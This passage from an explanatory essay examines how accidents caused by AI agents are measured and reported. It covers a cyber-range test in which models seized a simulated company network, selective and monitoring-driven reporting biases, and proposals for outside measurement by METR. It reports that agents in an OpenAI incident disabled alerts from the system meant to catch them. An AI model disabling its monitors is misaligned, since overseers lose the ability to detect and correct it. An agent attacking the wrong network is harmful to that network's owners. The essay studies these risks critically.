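The worst accident an agent could cause is also becoming more severe. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built without planting any weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A well-defended company would be a harder target, because the simulated network had no security staff to respond and a misconfigured router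 gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The agents were also following instructions, so the result shows how much damage an agent could do if it attacked the wrong network, but doesn't measure how often that would happen.

### How reporting distorts the picture

Journalists and companies are more likely to report a striking accident than a dull one. *Profitable Panic* compares coverage of AI incidents to coverage of plane crashes, where uneventful flights never make the news. Selective reporting can make accidents look more frequent, by leaving out uneventful runs, and more severe, by leaving out trivial accidents. If a developer has 1,000 trivial accidents and one serious one, and publishes only the serious one, its accidents will look rare and severe whatever its agents are like.

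OpenAI's reporting framework should reduce this bias, because it favors disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain. It will also make later reports hard to compare with earlier ones. If OpenAI discloses more minor cases, the average reported accident will become milder even if its models don't change.

Better monitoring and heavier use can both raise the number of accidents developers record while the true rate falls. Suppose that in one year agents complete a million rollouts and have an accident in one of every 1,000, and developers notice 10% of the accidents. They would count 100. If the next year brings 10 million rollouts, an accident in one of every 2,000, and monitors that catch 50%, they would count 2,500, which is 25 times as many even though the accident rate halved. Actual use is growing. ITPro mentions a surge in coding by agents at OpenAI, where researchers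 now spend around $600 a day on AI usage.

Other biases hide accidents. The agents in OpenAI's October report had disabled alerts from the system meant to catch them, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI said its first six reports covered behavior observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to the previous October, so OpenAI may have discovered some incidents long after they happened. Companies also decide much of what outsiders can examine, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

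Outsiders have rarely had the access needed to calculate how often agents cause accidents during training. In November, OpenAI agreed to let METR assess alignment and monitoring in its largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro. If METR published the number of rollouts, the number that monitors flagged at each level of severity, and an estimate of how many the monitors missed, other researchers could calculate this rate. Repeating the count on the next large run would show whether the rate was falling.
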